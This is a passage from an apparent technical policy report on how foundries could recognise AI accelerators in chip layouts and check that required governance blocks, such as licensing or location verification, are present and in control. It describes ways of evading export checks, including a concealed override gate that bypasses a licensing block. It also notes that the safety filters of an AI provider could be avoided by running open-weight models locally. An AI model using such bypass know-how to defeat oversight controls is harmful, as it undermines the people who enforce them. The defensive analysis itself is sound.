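Bitcoin mining chips compute hashes, which takes additions and bit shifts but no multiplication. They are usually small, because the work divides easily among the hundred or more chips in a machine. A customer who describes a die of several hundred square millimeters as a mining chip should therefore have to explain why it is so large. Size alone wouldn't prove the description false, because Nvidia once sold a card for mining other cryptocurrencies, the CMP 170HX, that used HBM and the same die as the A100,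 though Nvidia restricted much of the die's arithmetic.

### What HBM interfaces add

An HBM interface is easier to recognize than a multiplier. Each HBM stack has 1,024 data connections, or 2,048 in HBM4, the newest generation, whereas an ordinary memory chip usually has 32 or fewer. The matching circuitry on the processor is normally at the edge of the die next to the stack, under densely packed, tiny solder bumps. An industry standard sets the positions of the bumps on the memory, and many designers buy the interface as a finished block. A foundry can therefore look for a known pattern that appears once for every stack.

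Checking the interface would correctly classify several chips in the table. It would distinguish the A100 and H100 from the server CPUs, and it would catch the TPU v4, which can't be identified by transistor count. It wouldn't help with the L4, which uses ordinary graphics memory, or the Groq chip, which keeps its data in SRAM. From 2029, the L4 could also pass the transistor count test, because the limit for packages without HBM will be 40 billion.

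HBM indicates high memory bandwidth, which has uses other than AI. Fujitsu's A64FX, the processor in the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, has four stacks of HBM but only 8.8 billion transistors and a TPP of about 220. Some network chips also use HBM.

Memory bandwidth nevertheless matters for AI, and TPP doesn't measure it. A language model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the original H100, despite having less than a sixth of its TPP. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was outside 3A090.a.

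Bandwidth has since become part of the license policy for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) offers case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and names Nvidia's H200 as an example. A foundry can estimate the bandwidth by counting memory interfaces. The H200 has six memory stacks, with 6,144 data connections in total. At 6.25 gigabits per second each, they carry 4,800 gigabytes per second. At 9.6 gigabits per second, the same connections would carry about 7,400 and exceed the limit. As with the multipliers, the layout shows the number of connections but not how fast the customer will run them.

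A designer can also put the HBM interface on another die. In AMD's MI300X accelerator, the compute dies have no HBM interface because the dies beneath them connect to the memory. The Semiconductor Industry Association recognizes this possibility in its request to exempt small chips. As a fallback, it suggests limiting the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent such as a die-to-die connection. BIS's definition of HBM also covers fast memory that doesn't follow the industry standard, so a chip without the standard bump pattern may still have an HBM interface. A foundry that finds a wide connection to another die needs that die's layout too. If a different foundry makes that die, the customer may be the only one with both layouts.

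## Recognizing what a circuit does from its layout or netlist

To work out a chip's computing power, a foundry has to find its multipliers, which a layout file normally doesn't label. Researchers call this hardware reverse engineering, and most of them study it to learn what a thief could get from a stolen design or to look for malicious circuits in a finished chip.

The analyst first extracts the gates and wires from the layout to produce a netlist. The other four steps are dividing the netlist into groups of related gates, working out which storage elements together hold one number, matching groups of gates to known modules such as adders and multipliers, and interpreting what the modules do together. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) calls the extraction "physical" reverse engineering and the other steps "functional". The order of the functional steps depends on what the analyst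 wants to know.

A foundry can do the extraction almost perfectly. The later steps work fairly well on small circuits, and language models can now carry out some of them in minutes. But no one seems to have published an attempt to recognize a full-size AI accelerator this way.

### Extracting the gates

An outsider who has only the finished chip must destroy it to work out its circuit. The analyst removes the package, often with acid, then strips the die layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. Software joins up to 1,000 images and traces the wires and transistors. A speck of dust can hide a connection, and Karadağ and colleagues say a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip. Of the 40 publications in their survey that name a process node, only four deal with non-planar transistors, the kind used in every recent AI accelerator.

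A foundry avoids all of this because it has the exact shapes. The software that compares a layout with its schematic already traces the connections. Identifying the gates is also easy if the designer used the foundry's own standard cells. If the cells came from another company, the foundry has to work out what each type of cell does from its transistors, but only once.

| Step | Analyst with a finished chip | Foundry with the layout file |
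|---|---|---|
| See the shapes | Strips and photographs each layer | Has them already |
| Identify the gates | Learns each cell's function from images | Often supplied the cells |
| Trace the wires | Must find and repair image errors | Uses its standard software |
| Find registers and numbers | Has approximate cell positions | Has exact positions |
| Match modules | Compares them with known designs | Does the same, and may recognize memories it supplied |
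| Interpret the whole | Can run the chip and record its signals | Has no working chip, but can question the customer |

*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harder a layout is to analyze than a netlist. The researchers planted eight defects in a design of 2,072 cells and asked an AI agent, a language model that can run software on its own, to find them using the design's specification. Given only a layout without names, the agent wrote its own program to trace the wires. It passed in two of four valid runs, compared with three of five when it started from the netlist, and its median time rose from 25 minutes to 37. There were too few runs to compare the pass rates reliably, but extracting the circuit from the layout was clearly not a serious obstacle.

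Exact extraction also makes research on the later steps more relevant to foundries. Karadağ and colleagues criticize almost all netlist methods for assuming an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic when the netlist comes from photographs of a chip. The assumption is close to true for a foundry because it can extract the netlist exactly from the submitted layout.

### Finding registers and numbers

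A flip-flop stores one bit. An engineer writes a 16-bit register as a single object, but the netlist contains 16 separate flip-flops with nothing to show that they belong together. Grouping them again reveals where the chip stores numbers and how many bits each one has.

DANA, a method published in 2020, groups flip-flops into registers by following the flow of data. It ignores the gates between flip-flops and keeps only a map of which flip-flops feed which others. The bits of one register usually receive data from the same registers, send it to the same registers and share a clock signal. DANA repeatedly splits and merges groups according to these properties, then chooses the final grouping by majority vote.

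LADA adds the position of each cell, which a foundry has from the start. Design software places connected cells close together to keep the wires short, so the flip-flops of one register tend to be neighbors. Because some registers overlap and others spread across the die, LADA combines distance with the clock signals and data connections.

In *Layout and Dataflow Analysis*, Xu and Pagliarini (2026) compared the two methods, DANA and LADA, on nine designs, from a cipher with 151 flip-flops to the OpenTitan security chip with 22,203. They scored the groupings from 0 to 1, where 1 means every group matches a register in the original code. DANA averaged 0.86 and LADA 0.95. On 60 other open-source designs, DANA scored 0.87 and LADA 0.90. No design took longer than eight minutes.

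Some results were much worse than the averages. In an encryption circuit, DANA combined so many unrelated registers that only 26 percent of the flip-flops belonged to the main register in their group. LADA raised this to 65 percent. Both methods also depend heavily on clock gating, a common technique that saves power by stopping the clock to idle registers. Flip-flops in the same register usually share a gated clock, which nearly identifies them as a group. Without clock gating, the averages on the nine designs fell to 0.56 for DANA and 0.65 for LADA. AI accelerators use a lot of power, so their designers have good reason to use clock gating, and the higher scores are probably the better guide to how well the methods would work on them.

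Other methods learn from examples. *ReBERT* (2025) adapts the language model BERT to identify which bits form a word, a multi-bit number. As Tang, Liu and colleagues explain in *RTLREX* (2026), grouping bits into words reveals the inputs of an operation but not the operation itself. *ReIGNN* (2021) uses a graph neural network, which learns from how the parts of a circuit connect, to separate registers that hold data from those that store the control logic's state. This would help a foundry focus on the arithmetic rather than the control logic. According to *RELIC-GNN* (2025), its approach to the same problem can handle netlists of millions of gates.

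### Naming the modules

GNN-RE, a method from 2022, tries to identify which module each gate belongs to. It treats the netlist as a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as edges. According to *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022), each gate has a short initial description that includes its type, the gates around it, its number of inputs and outputs, and whether it connects to the circuit's external ports. A neural network combines each gate's description with those of its neighbors and predicts a label for the gate, such as "adder" or "multiplier".

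In *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) retested GNN-RE on its usual set of 37 small arithmetic circuits, using 22 for training. It scored 97 percent, roughly the share of gates it labeled correctly. An adder or multiplier can be built in several ways, and the score fell to 93 percent when the researchers rebuilt the test circuits with different internal designs.

Whole chips were much harder. Cai and colleagues trained the method on blocks from one small open-source chip and tested it on finding the processor core, memory interface and other blocks in a different one. The best version scored 84 percent overall but only 55 percent when every type of block counted equally, because it was much worse at some types than others. Training data was scarce because companies keep their designs secret, so the researchers had to use code written by language models. A foundry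 has thousands of real layouts, but it would need permission to train on them and someone to label them.

The high scores on small circuits also come from favorable test conditions. Karadağ and colleagues note that the original GNN-RE tests did not let the design software merge logic across module boundaries, as it often does in practice. Older methods compare parts of a netlist with standard examples, so they may miss an adder with an unusual design, according to *AppGNN* (2022), which studies circuits that save resources by calculating approximately.

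A neural network's label for a circuit is only a guess, but an analyst can often check it. The analyst first works out the order of the input bits from how many output bits each one can affect. In an adder, the lowest input bit can affect all the output bits, while the highest affects very few. The analyst then compares the circuit's outputs with the expected sums or products.

AI chips are convenient to check this way because they mostly use short numbers. An eight-bit multiplier has only 65,536 pairs of inputs and a 16-bit multiplier has about 4.3 billion, so a computer can try them all. A 32-bit multiplier has too many pairs to try and needs a mathematical proof, which Tang and colleagues say is difficult for conventional tools when a circuit contains a lot of multiplication. Isolating a single multiplier in an accelerator may be harder than checking it, since many designs add several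 products in one combined circuit.

### Interpreting the whole: the "Maggie" chip

*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2024) is the best public account of how much human work all this takes. It concerns a small iPhone 7 chip that Apple calls Maggie, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose logic circuits can be configured after manufacture. The researchers knew from leaked circuit-board plans and Apple's patents that Maggie controlled the phone's vibration motor, and they wanted to find out exactly how.

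They converted Maggie's configuration file into a netlist of 5,046 gates, then spent months analyzing it. Using their own software and manual inspection, they assigned 83 percent of the gates to registers, arithmetic units and other structures. Existing tools failed on the control logic because they rely on it forming a small loop separate from the rest of the circuit, and nearly all of Maggie's gates belonged to a single loop.

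The researchers got around this by observing the chip while it was running. They built a small circuit board that fitted between Maggie and the phone, recorded the signals and replayed them in a simulation. After weeks of following values through the circuit by hand, they wrote a Python program that behaved the same way. They gave it to a signal-processing expert, who recognized filters and a feedback controller in it.

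The team spent much of the time writing tools that others can now use. It used those tools to analyze a similar design of about 1,000 gates in a few days.

A foundry inspecting a new design couldn't record its signals because no working chip would exist yet. It could ask the customer for simulation inputs, but a dishonest customer could choose inputs that made the chip look harmless.

Maggie also shows why finding a multiply-accumulate unit is weak evidence that a chip is an AI accelerator. Almost all its data passed through four such units, which worked on 16-bit numbers. They performed the same basic operation that AI accelerators do, but used it to control a phone's vibration. An accelerator has tens or hundreds of thousands of these units.

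Klix and colleagues found that signal-processing designs were generally easier to analyze than general-purpose processors, which use the same registers for many different operations. The share of a design's logic gates that their software identified as arithmetic ranged from 1 percent in a processor to 91 percent in a signal-processing circuit. An AI accelerator should be one of the easier kinds of chip to analyze because its arithmetic is also very regular.

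### What language models have changed

Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing an AI accelerator. They designed a circuit of about 1,900 gates that computes softmax, a function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. They removed the names from the circuit's layout and gave the layout to Claude Opus 5.5. In less than ten minutes, the model extracted the netlist, corrected an error it had made in doing so, and wrote readable code that matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. It also identified the main parts, including a search for the largest value and a sum of exponentials.

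A copy of the netlist would also have matched the original, so the match alone doesn't prove that the model understood the circuit. The model's identification of the parts is better evidence. But this was one small design, and softmax is only a small part of what an accelerator does.

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) used a stricter test in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*. They counted a result as a success only if the recovered code was proved equivalent to the netlist and had removed more than 60 percent of the netlist's basic logic operations, which ruled out gate-by-gate copies. Their system, LOCA, divides a netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next value of a group of registers. Separate agents rewrite the pieces as readable code, and a mathematical tool either proves each version correct or returns an example where it fails.

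LOCA succeeded with 17 of 21 combinations of language model and circuit, compared with six when the model received the whole netlist at once. The largest circuit that the final version recovered, in one of four attempts, had 4,909 gates, about as many as Maggie. In a separate run, an earlier version recovered a multiply-accumulate unit of 570 gates, the basic building block of an accelerator. The earlier version also once recovered part of an Intel 80386 processor with 20,794 gates, for about $25.

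Tang and colleagues' RTLREX system recovered correct code for all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest. These circuits have no memory of earlier inputs, which makes them simpler than a working chip. Given only a complete table of another circuit's inputs and outputs, the system also recognized an exponential function for bfloat16, a number format common in AI chips.

These systems do in minutes or hours what might once have taken an expert weeks, but they mostly recover how a circuit works, and someone still has to decide what it is for. An AI company's safety filters might also block the work, since reverse engineering can look like hacking. In the HWRE-Bench defect tests, filters stopped seven of 44 runs with one model. A foundry could avoid an outside provider's filters and keep the customer's design in-house by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

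### Which results other researchers have reproduced

Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce published results across the field, including work on photographing chips and reading FPGA files. Of the 187 papers they surveyed, 31 offered software or data, in 30 separate packages. The team spent at least six hours on a package before giving up on it, and reproduced the main results of only seven papers. One of the seven was the study of Maggie, which shares three authors with the survey.

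DANA and GNN-RE were not among the seven. Most failures in the survey came from unpublished test circuits or scoring tools rather than software that wouldn't run. Other groups have since used both methods successfully. Xu and Pagliarini, using a different cell library, got an average of 0.86 for DANA, close to the 0.88 its creators reported. Cai and colleagues also got good results from GNN-RE on its own test circuits. Both methods evidently work on small academic designs, but there is much less evidence about commercial ones.

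Government laboratories and specialist companies may also have better tools than the public research describes. Only 10 percent of the papers with defense funding or affiliations, and 7 percent of those with industry affiliations, released their software or data.

### From thousands of gates to billions

A chip with 30 billion transistors is far larger than anything in these tests. If half its transistors are in memory and the average gate uses eight, it has about 1.9 billion gates.

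| Test | Gates | How many would fit in the large chip |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax circuit in HWRE-Bench | 1,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Largest circuit recovered by LOCA's final version | 4,909 | 390,000 |
| Maggie | 5,046 | 380,000 |
| Largest circuit recovered by an earlier LOCA | 20,794 | 91,000 |
| All 22 GNN-RE training circuits together | 58,036 | 33,000 |

Storage has grown just as much. An accelerator with 200,000 multiply-accumulate units, each keeping a 32-bit running total, needs 6.4 million flip-flops for the totals alone, nearly 290 times as many as OpenTitan has. The open-source program HAL, on which DANA and LADA run, was written for large designs. Wallat, Albartus and colleagues (2019), in *Highway to HAL*, chose a fast programming language because netlists can contain billions of gates. Even if HAL can load a netlist of that size, some analyses may not finish in a reasonable time.

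Chips repeat blocks of circuitry, which makes the problem smaller than these numbers suggest. The compute die in Huawei's Ascend 910B has 25 visible cores. If the layout file stores a core once and places it 25 times, the foundry only has to analyze one copy. Within that core, it can analyze one multiplier and search for others like it. If the file doesn't preserve the repeated blocks, software has to find them by comparing shapes or connections, which takes longer but is still easier than interpreting every gate separately.

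Fyrbiak and colleagues argue that reverse engineering always succeeds with enough resources, so the important question is how much time and money it takes. A foundry could continue its analysis during the months that the wafers are in production and hold the shipment if it found something wrong. But it might then be left with expensive wafers that it couldn't sell to anyone else, so it would still want at least a rough answer before starting production.

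### Would an AI accelerator stand out?

No published study appears to have tested whether someone can pick out AI accelerators from a mixture of commercial layouts or netlists. The case that they can be recognized therefore depends on what is known about their structure and on results from much smaller circuits.

Accelerators should be easy to recognize from their structure. The 200,000 or so multiply-accumulate units of an eight-bit accelerator at the TPP threshold would usually form regular grids, with large blocks of memory nearby to supply the data. Memory is especially easy to find because each bit uses the same tiny cell, which the foundry normally designed itself. Even a person looking at a picture of the layout might notice the pattern, much as a chip enthusiast identified the cores in photographs of Huawei's dies.

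Other chips contain the same structures, however. Phone processors include small AI accelerators. A phone chip with a TPP of 300 would have 12,500 eight-bit arithmetic units if they ran at 1.5 GHz. Chips for mobile-network base stations multiply large tables of numbers to aim radio signals. Graphics processors combine thousands of arithmetic units with large memories, and many now include circuits designed for AI. A program that looked only for multipliers and memory would flag all of these chips.

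Export controls depend mostly on how much a chip can compute, and less on what it is for. A graphics processor with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled whatever its purpose, so for the foundry, counting its multipliers accurately matters more than deciding whether it is "for AI".

Below that threshold, the foundry also has to know whether the chip is meant for data centers, which the layout may not show. Nvidia uses the same type of die in its L4 data-center accelerator and in some of its GeForce gaming cards. That die includes circuits for driving a monitor, so finding such circuits in a layout doesn't establish that the chip is for games.

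A foundry counting multiply-accumulate units on a large chip has good reason to combine a neural network's guesses with an exact check. If the network mislabels 3 percent of 1.9 billion gates, it makes 57 million mistakes. A simple eight-bit unit has roughly 550 gates, so that is enough mislabeled gates to make up more than 100,000 units. In practice, scattered errors wouldn't form complete multipliers, and the foundry could discard any candidate that didn't multiply correctly.

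Checking a customer's description of a chip would also be easier than identifying an unknown chip, because the foundry could spot a false description without understanding the whole design. Bitcoin mining doesn't use multipliers, so a chip described as a miner shouldn't contain a grid of 100,000 of them. A television chip should contain video circuits and perhaps a small AI unit, but its die shouldn't be full of identical arithmetic cores.

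A foundry could test how well this works on layouts it already has. It manufactures accelerators, graphics processors and phone chips for large designers whose products have published specifications. With their permission, it could give unlabeled layouts to an inspection team and compare the team's multiplier counts with the known figures. Researchers could start smaller with open-source designs such as NVDLA, Nvidia's AI accelerator. Either test would need to include many harmless chips, since a method that raises too many false alarms would soon be ignored.

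### Designs that conceal their function

All these methods are less useful if the layout doesn't reveal the chip's full function, and honest companies sometimes hide it to prevent theft.

The mildest protection is obfuscation that rearranges a circuit's gates without changing its function. It seems to offer little defense against current language models. LOCA succeeded in 35 of 39 runs on circuits that Efe and colleagues had disguised this way. Zhou and colleagues also found no clear effect, although their samples were too small to rule out a modest one.

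Logic locking is more effective because it removes information the analyst needs. Without the secret key, LOCA could recover only the locked circuit. One language model guessed the correct key in 69 of 120 attempts on small test circuits, but an analyst couldn't have confirmed the guesses without the original design or a working chip. A foundry, however, can ask the customer for the key and refuse the order if the customer won't provide it. Locking may also hide less from a foundry than from a thief, because a large grid of similar units could remain visible even when their exact function is unknown. Nobody seems to have tested this on an accelerator.

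Camouflaging makes different types of gate look alike under a microscope. It is aimed mainly at people who photograph finished chips and should be much less effective against the foundry, which needs the real structure to make the gates. Split manufacturing does hide information from the foundry, since the one that makes the transistors and memory cells may not see all the wires between them. That foundry could still notice an unusual amount of memory or a repeated pattern, but it might not be able to prove that the pattern was a set of multipliers.

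Even a complete layout may not reveal what a reconfigurable chip, such as an FPGA, will do. The foundry sees general-purpose logic, memory and often some fixed multipliers. The customer or a later owner decides how to connect them by loading a configuration file, as Apple did with Maggie. The foundry can count the fixed multipliers, but the general-purpose logic can be configured as additional multipliers, and a new configuration can change the chip's function long after it leaves the factory.

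## Checking that a required on-chip control is present

An inspector looks for AI accelerators that the customer may have hidden. If a law required every AI accelerator to contain a governance block, the foundry would also have to notice when the block was missing. The United States has no such requirement yet, but Congress may soon pass a bill that would be a step toward one.

### Proposed controls

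Location verification would let a seller or a government check that a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. In one common design, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, provided nobody has copied its key. A slow network can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

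A licensing circuit would stop or slow a chip that has no valid license. An authority signs a license for one chip and a limited amount of use. The chip checks the signature and counts down the remaining use as it computes. A smuggled chip would stop working once its license ran out.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would enforce a wider range of rules. A secure processor would monitor the accelerator's instructions and data from beside it and block any work that broke the rules, such as a training run above an agreed size. Governments and owners could agree on new rules after the chip had left the factory. An enclosure that reacts to tampering would protect the hardware.

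| Control | Does it have to stop the computation? | What the layout might contain | What the layout leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | No, it only reports | Key storage and a signing circuit | Each chip's key, the software that replies, the servers |
| Licensing | Yes | A signature checker, a counter and a connection that can stop the arithmetic units | The licenses |
| Flexible guarantees | Yes | A secure processor and its links to the accelerator, perhaps on another die | The rules and the enclosure |

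Many processors already contain a key and a signing circuit, which they use to check their own firmware. A location check might therefore need only new software, in which case a foundry comparing two generations of such a chip would see no difference.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law.

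The bill's definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the required mechanism need not be a circuit. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads these as alternatives from which Commerce would choose, and objects that periodic audits would give smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrived. If Commerce chose audits, a foundry would have nothing to look for in a layout. In addition, the main requirement applies to exported products, so it would not by itself oblige a foundry to inspect designs.

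Industry statements conflict on whether the most demanding option, in which the chip answers location pings, is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

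The bill's supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to it. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

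Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three bills to the defense bill, and says the text could appear within days. Newsroom America had listed the Chip Security Act as one of three candidates in November. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the act.

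### Why absence is hard to prove

Suppose Congress later passed a stricter law that required every AI accelerator to contain a licensing circuit but let each designer build its own. The foundry would have to decide whether a submitted layout contained one.

Showing that a circuit is absent is harder than showing that it is present, because the inspector has to rule out every form it could take rather than find one example and test whether it behaves as expected. A designer might build the license check as a compact block of gates, spread it across the die, let the design software merge it with neighboring logic, or run it as firmware on a small general-purpose processor. A chip that used firmware would comply with the law even though its layout contained no recognizable licensing circuit.

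Hepp and colleagues distinguish two results of reverse engineering, matching a group of gates to a library of known modules and complete functional identification, which is a reconstruction so exact that engineers could formally verify the design from it. An inspector can find a familiar circuit by matching, but needs something close to a complete reconstruction to be sure that no equivalent exists anywhere on the die. No one has published a complete reconstruction for a full-size accelerator.

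Even with a good recognition tool, a foundry would hold back designs from honest designers. Suppose the tool recognizes 90 percent of licensing circuits and never mistakes anything else for one. If 950 of 1,000 submitted accelerators comply, the tool finds the circuit in 855 and misses it in 95. The foundry would hold back those 95 along with the 50 that don't comply, so almost two-thirds of the designs it held back would be legal.

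The foundry also couldn't be confident in the 90 percent figure because, as Karadağ and colleagues point out, the field lacks shared benchmarks. And a dishonest designer could add a decoy that the tool recognizes but that doesn't affect the rest of the chip.

### Comparing the submission with a reference design

The law could avoid most of this by prescribing the exact layout of the governance block. A government, or a company it appointed, would supply the finished layout, and designers would have to place it in their chips unchanged. A foundry that didn't find this layout could refuse the order without proving anything about the rest of the chip, so any doubt would count against the designer.

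To compare the submitted block with the reference, software locates the block, which the designer may have mirrored or rotated, and subtracts the reference from the submission one layer at a time. Any shape left over is a difference. The software has to work on a flattened copy of the layout file, in which every shape appears in its final position. Otherwise, it could miss an extra wire that a customer has drawn through a perfect copy of the block from another part of the file.

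Some differences would have innocent causes, since designers often run wires over a block on the upper metal layers and fill empty areas with dummy metal. The reference design would need rules about which layers above it other circuits may use. The foundry should also compare the files before it applies computational lithography, which deliberately changes the shapes.

A foundry could also insert the block itself. Foundries already do this with some blocks that designers buy from outside vendors. The designer works with an outline that gives the block's size and connection points, and the foundry adds the full layout before making the masks. A customer who never receives the full layout has little opportunity to alter it.

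A fixed layout has drawbacks. Each manufacturing process has its own design rules, so the supplier would have to draw and test a new version for every process used to make AI chips. A security flaw in the block could affect every chip that contained it. Designers also couldn't use a better control of their own unless the law let them submit it for approval as another reference.

### Four findings

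A matching block may still do nothing. An inspector has to keep four findings apart, because each needs different evidence:

| Finding | What it means | Can a layout establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The reference block is in the design | Yes |
| Unmodified | The block matches on every layer, and no other circuit interferes with its interior | Yes, for the submitted file |
| In control | The chip cannot compute unless the block allows it | Sometimes, if the inspector has every die and can analyze the connections |
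| Active | The delivered chip has the right keys, firmware and settings, and any override is off | No |

The law may not need all four. A licensing block is useless unless it is in control, but a block that only reports its location does not have to be. If that block does not reply, the chip can keep computing, and the seller or the government then has to act.

The foundry checks control by tracing the block's connections to the rest of the chip. A licensing block might have a single output, called "permit", which is 1 while the license is valid and 0 otherwise. The chip could use this signal to stop the clock of its arithmetic units, as in ordinary clock gating.

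In one quick test, software maps the chip's clock wiring, deletes from the map the gates that the permit signal controls, and checks whether the clock can still reach an arithmetic unit. If it can, the block doesn't control that unit. The search needs to visit each connection only once, so it should be practical even on a very large chip.

But a path test can't show how a gate behaves, because the clock may pass through the right gate while another signal holds it open. The foundry therefore needs a proof that whenever permit is 0, no arithmetic unit receives a clock pulse, whatever the rest of the chip is doing. A mathematical tool can search for exceptions. It needs to analyze only the logic that affects the clocks, which is far less than the whole chip, although some of that logic may depend on registers elsewhere.

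The proof covers only the arithmetic units that the foundry has found, and to find them all the foundry must again solve the recognition problem. The law could make this easier by requiring the block to control the clock for the entire die, except for a short list of circuits needed for starting up and testing. The foundry would then have to check only that the exempt area contained no large array of multipliers. Designers would probably object, because a chip without a valid license could not display an error message unless the circuits for doing so were exempt.

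Other designs limit what such a proof can establish. If the block is on one die and the multipliers are on another, the foundry needs both layouts and an accurate plan of the package. In a logic-locked design, the connections may behave differently depending on the key. In a reconfigurable chip, the block also has to control the general-purpose logic, which the owner could configure as multipliers.

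### Evidence from hardware-Trojan research

No one seems to have published a test of a foundry checking for a governance block. The closest evidence comes from research on hardware Trojans, in which inspectors compare a manufactured chip with its design to detect tampering.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four real chips. A red team introduced ten differences per chip, four by adding a logic cell where the original had only filler and six by replacing one logic cell with another. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the team changed the design files because the researchers could not alter finished silicon. A blue team then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

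The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software aligned the photographs with the layout and looked for signs of logic where the layout had filler. It also compared each logic cell with another that had the same label.

The software found 37 of the 40 differences. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, about one per 6,600. Dust and debris affected 161 cells.

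In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the small vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright dots. Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier study had missed, but it produced thousands of false alarms on the 65 nm chip, where it misidentified other bright spots as vias.

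| Process node | Cells examined | 2023: differences found (of 10) | 2023: false alarms | 2026: replaced cells found (of 6) | 2026: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 | 360 | 6 | 91 |

The perfect score in 2026 depends on which cells the red team happened to replace. On the 28 nm chip, Dorschel and colleagues also found five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. Most of these pairs consisted of an inverter, which reverses a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. An attacker who swapped cells within such a pair would probably have escaped detection. Better microscopes would help only partly, because the cells look more alike on the smallest node.

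A foundry checking a submitted file has a much easier comparison to make, because it doesn't have to deal with dust, blurred images or badly aligned photographs. The file also contains every layer, so an inverter and a buffer that look the same from the back of a chip still differ somewhere in the drawing. The foundry also avoids photographing each chip, the slowest step, which took between 23 and 53 hours, compared with at most five for the detection software.

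In another respect the foundry's task is harder. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is harmless and that any tampering happens during manufacturing or transport, so they can treat every difference between the layout and the finished chip as suspicious. A foundry checking for a governance block has to suspect the layout itself, and it has a trusted reference only for the block, not for the millions or billions of gates around it.

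A second experiment by Dorschel and colleagues shows how much those surrounding gates could matter. They altered layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor core of the kind a governance block might contain. Ibex normally checks whether a program has permission to use protected resources. The researchers made this check always pass by swapping two cells in a 28 nm layout, or three in a 65 nm layout. They did not manufacture the altered designs, but they confirmed that the swaps needed no new wiring.

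An exact comparison would immediately reveal a change like that if the customer made it inside the reference block, but would miss it if the customer made it just outside, where the block's output reaches the rest of the chip.

Someone could also alter the file after the foundry had approved it. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues describe a contest on this kind of attack. Four teams totaling 23 designers tried to protect 7 nm layouts, and three experts playing a dishonest foundry employee tried to add malicious logic to them. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080, but even the best-protected layouts had weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

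The foundry should therefore repeat the comparison on the file from which it makes the masks. Dorschel and colleagues also recommend some cheaper precautions, including authenticated file submission, strict limits on who can open the files, and a log of every change. They suggest avoiding cells that look alike, too. Leaving out the five indistinguishable pairs of cells increased the area of their 28 nm processor by only 0.013 percent. The supplier of a governance block could do the same, which would make the block easier to verify in a finished chip.

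### A matching block that controls nothing

Suppose a customer submits an accelerator with 220,000 eight-bit multiply-accumulate units and the official licensing block. The foundry compares the layout with the reference and finds the block, with every layer matching. It then traces the permit wire to gates that control the clocks of arithmetic units, so the chip appears to comply so far.

The wire doesn't go straight to those gates, however. It first passes through an OR gate, whose output is 1 if either of its inputs is 1. The other input is a signal called "override":

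| Permit | Override | Do the units run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |

If the foundry simulates the chip with the override off, the block appears to work correctly, but in the last row the units run without a license. A tool that tried to prove that the units always stop when permit is 0 would fail and return that row as a counterexample.

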